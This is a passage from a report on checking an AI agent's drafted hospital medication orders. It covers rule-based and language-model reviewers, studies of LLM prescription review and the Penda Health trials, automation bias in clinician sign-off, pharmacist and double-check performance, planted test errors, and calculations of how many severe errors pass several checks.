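3. It also flags 2.6% of the correct orders, which is about 2,570.
4. Of roughly 3,420 warnings, 850 are real, or 25%.

If 5% of the orders are wrong, the reviewer gives 4,250 real warnings and 2,470 false ones, so 63% are real. The general formula is:

**Share of warnings that are real = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)**

Here p is the share of orders that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate. The same formula shows how differently three of the reviewers would behave on a ward:

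| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Real warnings if 1% of orders are wrong | Real warnings if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 71% | 1% | 42% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 2.6% | 25% | 63% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 96% | 14% | 6% | 27% |

The reviewer that catches the most errors, gpt-oss 120B, would also be the most tiresome to use. At an error rate of 1%, staff would have to open about 15 warnings to find one wrong order.

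These percentages are uncertain because the false-alarm rate of 2.6% comes from only five of the 193 correct runs. The true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. At an error rate of 1%, anywhere from 13% to 44% of Gemma's warnings could therefore be real. A hospital needs to run its reviewer on several thousand correct orders before it can predict the number of false alarms.

The agent in the running example gets 6.5% of its 100,000 drafts wrong each year. With Gemma as the reviewer, the hospital would get about 8,000 warnings a year, or 22 a day, and 69% of them would be correct. Most would be about minor errors, and only about one a day would be about a severe error. If the reviewer caught severe errors at its average rate, it would still miss 75 of the 500, and the hospital can let only 10 through.

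As the agent makes fewer errors, a larger share of the reviewer's warnings are false alarms. If the agent only renewed prescriptions and kept to the 0.2% error limit suggested earlier, just 6% of the warnings would identify real errors. A hospital should therefore recheck its reviewer's settings whenever the agent improves.

### Models that check pharmacists' work

Several studies have tested language models as reviewers of prescriptions that people wrote or that researchers invented to resemble them. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) planted 91 errors in 40 invented hospital cases from 16 specialties. Six pharmacists looked for the errors with and without advice from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. They found 46% of the errors without the model and 61% with it. In an earlier comparison of several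 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone had found 51%.

The gain looks useful, but the differences between the three arrangements were not statistically significant (P = 0.38). *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) wrongly cites them as significant. For errors that could cause serious harm, the model caught 52% alone and 66% together with a pharmacist, about one and a half times as many as pharmacists caught without it. But pharmacists found only 43% of wrong doses with the model's help, compared with 52% without it. Ong and colleagues point out that dosing conventions differ between places and that the model had learned from general text. The poorer result on doses is a concern for potassium orders, where the dose is most of what there is to check.

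Liu and colleagues found a much larger effect with 213 real outpatient prescriptions from a Shanghai hospital, 62 of them inappropriate. Two junior pharmacists found 34 of the 62 (55%) on their own. With the help of a small open model running on the hospital's own server, they found 61 (98%) in half the time. The model alone flagged all 62, along with 15 of the 151 appropriate prescriptions. The pharmacists dismissed ten of these false alarms and accepted the other five. They also dismissed one correct flag, which was the only inappropriate prescription they missed with the model's help.

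The type of error probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. In Shanghai, 51 of the 67 separate errors were drugs that didn't fit the recorded diagnosis, and the model had the official leaflet for every drug. It had no laboratory results or kidney function data, so it couldn't have judged a potassium dose. The sample contained no significant drug interactions. The pharmacists had at most two years' experience, and more senior ones might have gained less.

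Giving the model a drug leaflet may matter a lot for this kind of check. In *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, Huang, Sun and Liu (2026) gave five chat models 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacy competition. The models had internet access but no prepared reference text, and they found between 45% and 70% of 270 known problems. On average, they caught only 41% of the drugs that didn't fit the diagnosis. Two of the problems were missing allergy test records, which the five models caught in only one of ten attempts. But reference text doesn't always help, and it made Claude slightly worse in the study by Ong and colleagues.

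### Finding a problem and fixing it

The NHS study, *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, shows that correcting a prescription is harder than flagging it. The reviewing system, built on gpt-oss-120b, read the coded records of 277 patients from north-west England, and an experienced clinician then judged its findings. The system flagged all 206 patients who had a prescribing problem and correctly cleared 59 of the 71 (83.1%) who did not.

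Its advice was much less reliable. It correctly identified all the problems in 121 of the 206 patients, but it also proposed the right solution in only 71 (34% of the 206). Including the patients it correctly cleared, its output was fully correct for 130 of the 277 (46.9%).

Only 14% of the system's failures were factual mistakes. The rest came from applying sound knowledge to the wrong situation. One patient took ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, as a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet. The system called this a duplicate and recommended stopping the smaller one, but the patient needed both because no single tablet contains the intended 3.75 mg. It correctly recommended that another patient come off amitriptyline, but at once instead of by reducing the dose gradually. A hospital should therefore let a reviewing model hold an order and explain why, and leave the correction to a clinician.

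The system may not do as well in routine use, for two reasons. First, the clinician saw its findings before forming an opinion and may have been swayed by them. When the researchers ran the system ten times on each patient, it flagged patients it had first cleared 37% of the time. They calculated that a system this inconsistent should agree with a fixed standard in about 88% of cases, yet the clinician agreed with it in 96%. Second, the researchers chose patients so that many would have problems. If only 10% of patients had one, about 40% of the system's flags would be correct.

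### Penda Health: effects on errors

The best evidence from live care comes from Penda Health, the chain of Kenyan clinics mentioned earlier. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, see most of its patients. Penda's reviewing tool, AI Consult, sends the record to GPT-4o whenever the clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the medications. The tool then displays one of three signals:

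- **Green:** no concern.
- **Yellow:** a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore.
- **Red:** a serious concern, which the clinician has to read before continuing but may overrule.

Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy. By then, clinicians had usually explained the treatment and found it awkward to change it. Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit where the tool worked as intended. A clinical officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and, after the tool checked her work, referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She said she would have missed the defect on any other day.

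Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had given the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. Physicians who didn't know about the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Treatment errors occurred in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. These rates are high partly because the raters defined errors broadly, including missing advice to the patient. The raters also often disagreed with each other (kappa of 0.22 for treatment errors).

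The improvement depended on getting clinicians to act on the warnings. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that chance could explain. Penda then began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%.

The physicians who rated the visits found a treatment error in 34% of those that ended with a green signal for treatment, compared with 68% of those that ended with a red one. A doctor therefore could not safely take a green signal as approval of the treatment.

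OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis. A later randomised trial had a different funder, the Gates Foundation, and was sponsored by the health organisation PATH, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The trial report, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026), covers 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits were again more likely to find the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool (odds ratios of about 1.7 for both).

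The trial found no clear difference in two more specific measures of prescribing, the correct use of antibiotics and wrong prescriptions for malaria drugs, though few patients contributed to either comparison. The raters in both studies worked from what the clinician had written, so better ratings may reflect better notes as well as better decisions.

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red warnings. The experts judged 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought 72% of these decisions were unjustified, which means that much of the tool's potential benefit was lost after the warning appeared.

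### Penda Health: effects on patients

Neither study showed that patients did better. In the first, Penda called patients eight days after the visit, and 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those whose clinician did not. The difference was not significant, and only about 39% of patients answered. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

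The trial's main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues put the plausible effect between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Deaths and hospital admissions were also similar, affecting 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it.

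The 1998 study of order entry also found fewer errors without a clear drop in injuries. Most of Penda's patients had infections or other illnesses they would have recovered from anyway. Hospital patients are sicker, so a reviewer that stops wrong orders could prevent more harm there, but that remains to be tested and would take a very large trial. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that even in Penda's clinics, detecting a modest effect on deaths and admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

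## Designing sign-off by clinicians and pharmacists

In the main commercial products, nothing an agent drafts takes effect until a doctor signs it. Like the rules and the reviewing model, the doctor's review misses some wrong orders, and a hospital can measure what share it misses. Penda's clinicians often ignored good warnings, but with drafted orders the bigger worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, without enough checking.

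### How people respond to wrong advice

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 Australian medical students in their last two years each prescribe for nine fictional patients. Every patient's list included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. In some cases the simulated order entry system warned about that drug. In others it missed it and warned about a safe drug instead. In the rest it gave no alerts, and the students knew there would be none.

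| Alerts | Dangerous drug missed | Safe drug withheld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped greatly, but the students did worse with wrong alerts than with none, even though the researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference. Interruptions and longer drug lists made no clear difference. Some students may have removed the drug named in the false alert and stopped looking because they thought they had found the problem, so a system that only missed an error might do less harm than these figures suggest.

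Wrong AI advice can also mislead qualified doctors. In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of the doctors were offered advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group offered sound advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the scores on the other three cases were unaffected, the drop on the flawed ones was about 28 points. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, so the effect on those who read the advice could be larger.

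Experience partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers graded 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

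Those experiments tested alerts and diagnoses. Signing a drafted order is probably more like sending a drafted message, because the doctor starts with a finished text and can approve it with a click. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. (This is probably the study of drafted messages that Fox and colleagues cited.) At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. A summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, gives the range as 13 to 15 (65% to 75%). Three-quarters of the physicians thought the drafts were safe to use.

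Only 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited, so some physicians changed the wording and left the error in. This matters because the share of drafts that doctors edit is easy to pull from a record system. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) reports that physicians change a median of 9% of the words in AI-written notes and sign nearly one in seven without any changes. Those figures would be alarming only if the notes were inaccurate, so a hospital can't use them to judge how carefully its doctors read.

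### Verification by pharmacists

A pharmacist normally sees the order after the doctor signs it. EQUIP reported near-perfect interception, but only of the errors that ward pharmacists noticed.

Studies that plant errors avoid this problem, and they report lower catch rates. In the study by Ong and colleagues and in the Shanghai study, pharmacists working without a language model caught only about half of the problems. In another simulation, 25 pharmacists recognised 67.3% of test orders with a safety problem and took the right action on 64.5%, but they recognised 98.9% of orders that raised an issue with the hospital's list of approved drugs. Their most common obstacles were unclear responsibility and a feeling that the problem was unimportant. A hospital could clarify responsibility by stating which errors in an agent's orders the pharmacist is expected to catch.

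Interception can also work very well. In the 1990s, a hospital introduced an order entry system whose screen led doctors to order wrong doses of potassium chloride. In the two periods that followed, staff intercepted 82 of 86 and then 106 of 107 potentially harmful errors, most of them involving potassium. These errors were frequent and alike, so staff presumably learned to expect them. The potassium errors disappeared once the hospital redesigned the potassium screens. If pharmacists keep correcting the same mistake in an agent's drafts, the hospital should have the vendor fix the agent, because a pharmacist who is new or having a busy night could easily miss it.

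Workload has a smaller effect than some reports imply. Pharmacy Times' *What makes pharmacist mistakes more likely* describes a study at a Houston medical centre, where pharmacists made 2.58 errors per 100 shifts when they verified 100 to 200 orders a shift, 8.44 at 201 to 400 orders and 11.11 above that. This looks like a fourfold increase, but the busier pharmacists also checked more orders:

1. At 150 orders a shift, 100 shifts make 15,000 orders, so 2.58 errors is 1.7 per 10,000 orders.
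2. At 300 orders a shift, 8.44 errors is 2.8 per 10,000.
3. Above 400 orders a shift, 11.11 errors is at most 2.8 per 10,000.

The risk per order therefore rose by about two-thirds and then levelled off. These figures come from a thesis, *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations*, which used voluntary error reports. Busy pharmacists may have had less time to file reports, so the true effect of workload may be larger.

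### Independent and primed double-checks

Hospitals have long asked two nurses to check dangerous drugs, and their experience is useful for designing sign-off. The second nurse's check is independent if she works out the dose from the order and the patient's details without knowing the first nurse's answer, and primed if she starts from that answer. *Independent Double Checks*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe, says it contains 5 units of insulin and asks a colleague to check it. A doctor reviewing an agent's draft order is primed in the same way, because she sees a dose, such as 40 mEq, before working one out herself.

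In practice, double-checks are nearly always primed. Observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of these, but nurses did an independent check for 36 and a primed check for another 3,296. Where the policy applied, error rates were nearly the same with a double-check as without one (72 and 71 errors per 100 doses), although a check took the second nurse more than six minutes on average.

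In a randomised simulation from March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared and gave drugs with planted errors, sometimes alone and sometimes in pairs.

| Nurses | Errors caught by one nurse | Errors caught by an independent double-check |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
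| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

If the second nurse had caught 66.3% of the errors the first one missed, the pair would have caught about 89%. The actual gain from the second check was 11 points, only half of what it could have been. One reason was social loafing, or making less effort because someone else shares the task. Less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first of two checkers. Doctors could do the same if they know that a pharmacist, a set of rules and a language model will also check the order.

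*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a systematic review of 13 studies, found too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) is more positive. It lists studies in which double-checks caught up to 95% of errors, but also one in which pairs of nurses caught only 33% of dosing errors. It still recommends double-checks only for a few high-risk tasks, because staff who have to double-check everything do it superficially. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* adds that a record of a completed check doesn't show that anybody did it independently or paid attention. A doctor's electronic signature on an order doesn't show this either.

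### Why attention falls as errors become rare

Suppose a doctor signs 40 of the agent's drafts every working day. The better the agent, the longer she waits between severe errors:

| Severe error rate | Drafts per severe error | Working days between severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 25 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 250 |

At the lowest rate, she sees about one severe error a year. On all the other days, careful reading takes time that other patients need and turns up nothing serious. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a much-cited review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed overreliance on automation in aviation, medicine and the military to how people allocate attention. On this view, a doctor stops reading closely because she has learned, correctly, that the drafts are usually right, not because she is lazy.

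According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, Biro and colleagues suspected that this had happened in their experiment because most of the drafts were sound. But four of the 18 drafts (22%) had errors. The advice was wrong in 30% of Dratsch's later mammograms and in half of the cases given to one group in Pakistan. None of these experiments shows how well doctors catch an error that appears once in 200 or 1,000 drafts. Doctors may well miss a larger share of errors on the ward, although people who know they are in a study could catch either more or fewer than tired staff would.

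When an agent improves, the number of errors that reach patients can therefore fall by less than the number it makes, or even rise. The agent in the running example makes 500 severe errors a year, and its checks may miss 2% of them, so 10 reach patients. Suppose an update cuts the 500 errors to 100. If the checks still miss 2%, only two reach patients. But if the staff relax and the checks miss 10%, 10 reach patients again, and at 15%, 15 do, which leaves patients less safe than before the update.

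This can happen only up to a point. If the agent makes 10 severe errors a year, no more than 10 can reach patients, even if nobody reads the drafts. The risky stage comes earlier, when the agent is good enough for doctors to trust but still makes many more severe errors than the hospital can allow. A hospital should measure its doctors' catch rate again after every major improvement to the agent.

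### What the approval screen should show and ask

The doctor can check the potassium order quickly if the screen shows the latest result with its time, the patient's kidney function and any potassium already ordered. Making the check easier seems to help, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. The screen should take the data directly from the record, because an agent that has misread 2.9 as 3.1 would repeat the mistake in a summary.

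The agent's own explanation is a less reliable aid. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase overreliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. A clinician can easily check "0.4 below 3.5, so 40 mEq" against the potassium result. A paragraph on why a patient needs a particular heart drug may only make a wrong choice sound convincing. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that radiologists seemed to follow the AI too closely when it gave a list of possible diagnoses as its explanation, and did better with step-by-step reasoning that they could inspect.

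Doctors may not use the data they are shown. Students in the study by Lyell and colleagues had easy access to the drug reference but still missed most of the dangerous drugs when the alerts were wrong. Lyell and colleagues also mention studies in which people looked at all the necessary information and still followed wrong advice.

Another option is to ask the doctor for her own decision first. The screen would show the potassium of 3.1 and an empty dose field, and reveal the agent's 40 mEq only after she had entered a number, so the agent's dose couldn't influence hers. *Trusting the Tool* reports that deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation reduces overreliance, but the evidence from medicine is mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its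 opinion first or second. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 trial of methods for making doctors reconsider their diagnoses, and the trial's title calls those methods ineffective.

Asking the doctor for her order before showing her the agent's removes much of the reason for having an agent, since she has to work out the order herself. It is probably worth the time for insulin and chemotherapy but not for a routine blood test. It also lets the hospital see when the agent changes a doctor's mind. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a measure of automation bias based on cases where wrong advice overturns a correct human judgement. If doctors often enter 40 mEq and then accept the agent's mistaken 80, the hospital has direct evidence of this bias.

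A simpler measure is to make the doctor confirm particular details. ISMP cites a simulation in which a second nurse caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with a general checklist and 80% with one that included a specific instruction to verify the patient's identity. For an agent's order, the doctor could select the patient's name from several similar ones, or type the dose into a blank field instead of ticking a box next to it. Copying a dose that is still visible on the screen would be little better than ticking a box. Doctors could start making these confirmations without thinking too if every order required them, so the hospital should keep them for orders where a wrong patient or dose would be dangerous.

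The screen could also warn the doctor which drafts are doubtful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from 2026, 72 doctors judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which was deliberately wrong in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy score and a traffic-light rating for each case, calculated from the ratings of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A hospital could use its reviewing model in the same way. But a false green light could make a doctor less careful than no light, and the green signals at Penda were often wrong.

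### Reviewing fewer orders more carefully

An agent can draft orders much faster than people can read them. If doctors spend 30 seconds on each of 100,000 drafts a year, the hospital needs about 830 hours of their time. At two minutes each, it needs more than 3,300 hours, or about two full-time jobs. Careful reviewing can use up the time drafting was supposed to save. A study presented in July 2026 found that the time doctors spend correcting errors and unnecessary detail in AI-drafted messages may outweigh the drafts' benefit, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). A hospital should time doctors who are reviewing properly before it counts the hours an agent saves.

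A hospital can also limit how many drafts one person may sign in an hour and send the rest to a colleague. The Houston figures offer only weak support for any particular limit, and one of the studies on ISMP's list found that workload did not affect double-checkers, who caught 95% of planted errors. The hospital can probably set the best limit by measuring how its own catch rate changes as the queue gets longer.

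Sending only risky orders to a person saves time and means that more of the orders they review contain errors. *Resolution rate of prescribing errors after advice from a specialised hospital pharmacist* describes a hospital where pharmacy technicians passed on 1,914 of 145,574 prescriptions (1.3%) for a pharmacist to check. The pharmacist found errors in 448 of them, nearly one in four. Doctors resolved 94% of the errors that the researchers could follow up.

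The weak point is the 98.7% of prescriptions that the technicians did not pass on. At the EQUIP error rate of 8.8%, the hospital's doctors would have written about 12,800 wrong prescriptions, including about 900 in the most severe group. The two studies define errors differently, but 8.8% is so far above the 1.3% passed on that the technicians must have let many errors through. AI now does some of this sorting. *When Silence Signals Safety*, a 2026 editorial, warns that staff may take the absence of an alert to mean that an order is correct.

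A hospital can reduce this risk by choosing orders for review by type, so that every order for insulin or intravenous potassium goes to a pharmacist even if the software rates it as safe. It can also send the pharmacist a random sample of the orders that skipped review, using the 3/n rule to set the sample size.

Pharmacists may not naturally spend more time on riskier orders. Dakwa, Marshall and Chaffee recorded pharmacists' screens to see whether they spent longer on more complex orders, and could not establish that they did. They also calculated how much time a hospital could save by letting the simplest orders skip pharmacist review. Patients would benefit only if pharmacists spent the saved time on the orders that needed it.

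### Planting test errors

The most direct way to find out whether reviewers are paying attention is to plant errors in their queue, the same fault injection that researchers use on agents. For the potassium order, it could work like this:

1. Software copies a correct draft, changes 40 mEq to 80, and puts the copy in the doctor's queue in place of the original.
2. The server blocks the altered order, so it can't reach the pharmacy even if the doctor signs it.
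3. As soon as she signs or rejects it, the screen tells her that it was a test and shows her the correct draft.
4. The hospital records whether she caught the error and how long she took.

The errors have to be realistic, so this one doubles the dose instead of multiplying it by ten. The hospital should also count how often reviewers reject correct drafts.

If the doctors catch 45 of 60 planted errors, their measured catch rate is 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 84%. To show that they miss fewer than 2%, the hospital would need about 150 planted errors with no misses. One doctor would take years to see that many at a tolerable frequency, so the hospital will have to pool the results by ward or by type of order.

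Planting errors in live records is risky. The doctor might be called away while the altered draft is on her screen, or tell a nurse to give 80 mEq before signing. Practice patients avoid this risk, but reviewers may recognise them and check their orders more carefully than usual. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation with planted hazards in which staff gave an opioid. They found or avoided a median of six of the eight hazards, but only 55% noticed a documented allergy, and they completed a median of one of the seven items in the required double-check. A hospital could start with such exercises and move to live tests for low-risk orders once it has shown that the block works.

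Simulation is the best way to test whether doctors notice missing orders, because a live test would mean hiding a draft that a patient needs. The simulation could give a doctor a queue with no potassium order for a patient whose potassium is 3.1 mmol/L and record whether she notices. She probably won't if the screen shows only the drafts, but a list of abnormal results beside the queue would give her a chance.

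### Does sign-off protect patients?

Critics suspect that sign-off mainly moves the blame. The software company and the hospital can both say that a doctor approved the order, even if she had ten minutes to review 40 drafts. Clinicians are also responsible for the final text of AI-written notes, but automation bias and a lack of time and training limit their ability to find errors, according to *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*. Similarly, ISMP notes that many practitioners see nurses' double-checks primarily as a way of sharing responsibility.

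Responsibility might make people more careful, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability as well as with the task and the screen. But accountability can't give a doctor more time to read or show her a result that the screen leaves out, so it is a poor substitute for a workable review. (Who is legally responsible is a question for a later section.)

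The best argument for sign-off is that the doctor knows things the record doesn't contain. She may have heard at the bedside that the patient has been taking his wife's potassium tablets, or seen that he can't swallow. The rules and the reviewing model would both pass an order for 40 mEq of potassium by mouth, because it matches everything in the record. *When Silence Signals Safety* describes the traditional pharmacist's review as a judgement about the patient's other illnesses, the course of treatment and what the prescriber intended. The reviewing model in the NHS study also struggled mainly with context.

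This argument works only if the person signing knows something about the patient that the agent hasn't read. A doctor covering several wards at night may not, and her signature then adds only a second reading of the same record, which software might do more consistently. A hospital should therefore send each draft order to someone who has recently seen the patient. If the order can't wait for that person, the screen should list the facts the covering doctor needs to confirm at the bedside.

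People reviewing drafts do catch errors, but in the most comparable experiment they missed about two-thirds or more of the planted ones. A hospital relying only on review of that quality could not hold severe errors to 10 a year. Its safety case should use the catch rate that its own reviewers achieve on planted errors. If they catch 30% of planted wrong potassium doses, the safety case should use 30%, even if a vendor gives assurance that a clinician approves every order.

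## Calculating how many errors pass all the checks

The hospital's limit of 10 severe errors a year applies to errors that reach patients, so the hospital has to calculate how many get past all the checks. A doctor who misses half of the wrong orders they review may still be good enough if the rules and the reviewing model have already stopped most of the errors.

In the best-known model of such a system, the psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every barrier has holes that open and close at random, and a hazard reaches the patient only when the holes line up, according to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide (or Bias) the Understanding and Analysis of Risks* describes the model's two kinds of weakness. Active failures are mistakes by frontline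 staff, such as a doctor who clicks past a potassium warning. Latent failures come from management or design, such as a decision to switch off the hospital's kidney alerts.

The model explains why several mediocre checks can protect patients well. But that protection depends on the checks missing different errors, and a hospital can't assume that they do.

### Multiplying the miss rates

To reach the patient, an error has to pass every check in turn:

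**Share of errors that pass three checks = m₁ × m₂ × m₃**

Here m₁ is the first check's miss rate, m₂ is the second check's miss rate among the errors the first missed, and m₃ is the third check's miss rate among the errors the first two missed.

The agent in the running example makes 500 severe errors a year. Suppose that the rules catch 70% of severe errors, a second language model 85%, and the clinician who signs the order 50%. These rates are illustrative. The 70% assumes that the software blocks a flagged draft, because doctors dismiss most alerts. The 50% is better than physicians managed with AI-drafted messages. If the checks miss errors independently, the calculation is simple:

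1. The rules miss 30% of the 500 errors, which leaves 150.
2. The second model misses 15% of those, which leaves about 22.
3. The clinician misses half of those, so about 11 reach patients.

That is just over the limit of 10.

The 15% is doubtful, however, because it is the model's miss rate for all severe errors, and the 150 that the rules missed may be harder to find. Suppose that half of an agent's dose errors are tenfold and half are twofold, and that two checks, working independently, each catch every tenfold error and miss 60% of the twofold ones. Each check misses 30% of the errors overall, so multiplying the two rates predicts that 9% will pass both. But 18% pass, because twofold errors are harder for both checks to catch. Both checks miss 36% of them (60% × 60%), and they are half of the total.

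### The THERP formulas

Engineers who study human error in nuclear plants have the same problem. A technician who sets up a test instrument wrongly, for example, may go on to misadjust every device he tests with it. Swain and Guttmann (1983), in *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, allowed for this in a method called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). It has five levels of dependence, each with its own formula. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine the five into one:

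**Miss rate after an earlier miss = a + (1 − a) × k**

Here k is the check's own miss rate and a is the degree of dependence. At 0% the earlier miss makes no difference, and at 100% the next check always misses too. These are the results for the hospital:

| Dependence | a | Second model misses | Clinician misses | Severe errors reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 15% | 50% | 11 |
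| Low | 5% | 19% | 53% | 15 |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 27% | 57% | 23 |
| High | 50% | 58% | 75% | 65 |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 100% | 150 |

The hospital exceeds its limit for severe errors at every level of dependence between the checks. When dependence is high, the number that reach patients is more than six times the limit, even though each check performs no worse on its own.

These numbers are useful for testing a safety case but not for predicting what will happen. Swain and Guttmann made the formulas for people doing tasks in nuclear plants, not for software. According to Yang and Park, the values of *a* had no documented technical basis. Swain and Guttmann's handbook recommended revising them, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. The formulas also give different results when the same checks are done in a different sequence. At high dependence, for example, 93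 severe errors would reach patients if the clinician's check came before those of the rules and the model.

Yang and Park's estimates of a ranged from 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions by student operators on a nuclear plant simulator. Each estimate depends on only one or two students who failed both actions, so the range is very uncertain. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2022), in *Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System*, describe a newer method from the US nuclear regulator that uses values equivalent to an a of 5%, 10% or 30% for one kind of dependence. If a were 30% at both steps, about 39 severe errors would reach the hospital's patients.

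A hospital can measure the miss rate it needs instead of choosing a value. Suppose it plants 200 severe errors and the rules miss 60. If the second model then misses 15 of those 60, m₂ is 25%, and about 19 severe errors a year would reach patients. With only 60 errors in the sample, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 38%, which means 11 to 28 severe errors a year. The hospital can narrow that range because software can easily run thousands of planted errors through the automated checks. Clinicians have much less time, so the hospital should test them mainly on errors that have passed both automated checks.

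### Rules and reviewing models together

The planted-error study, *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, provides a test of the multiplication rule. The rule-based checker missed 29% of the errors, and a majority vote of the six reviewing models missed 13%. If their misses were independent, 3.8% of the errors would pass both checks. Together the checks would then catch 96%, compared with the 97% they actually caught.

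The number of errors of each type that got past them explains this good result:

| Planted error | Number | Missed by the rules | Missed by a majority of reviewers | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong code | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Misreported value | 60 | 18 | 39 | about 12 |
| Order that contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Order reported but never sent | 60 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
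| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong patient or tenfold dose error | 78 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All errors | 416 | 120 | 56 | about 12 |

Between them, the rules and the reviewers caught every error except about one in five misreported values. The 97% figure therefore depends on the mix of errors in the study. If 3% of the hospital's 500 severe errors passed both checks, 15 would reach the clinician. If all 500 were misreported values, such as a potassium of 3.1 that the agent reads as 3.6, about 100 would. A hospital should calculate this separately for each type of error and add up the results.

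Combining the six reviewers with each other helped much less. They mostly missed the same errors, so their majority vote scored only about 0.85 for telling faulty runs from correct ones, compared with 0.81 for the best single reviewer. A hospital that already has one good reviewing model would probably gain more from better rules than from five more models.

### Shared data and misplaced trust

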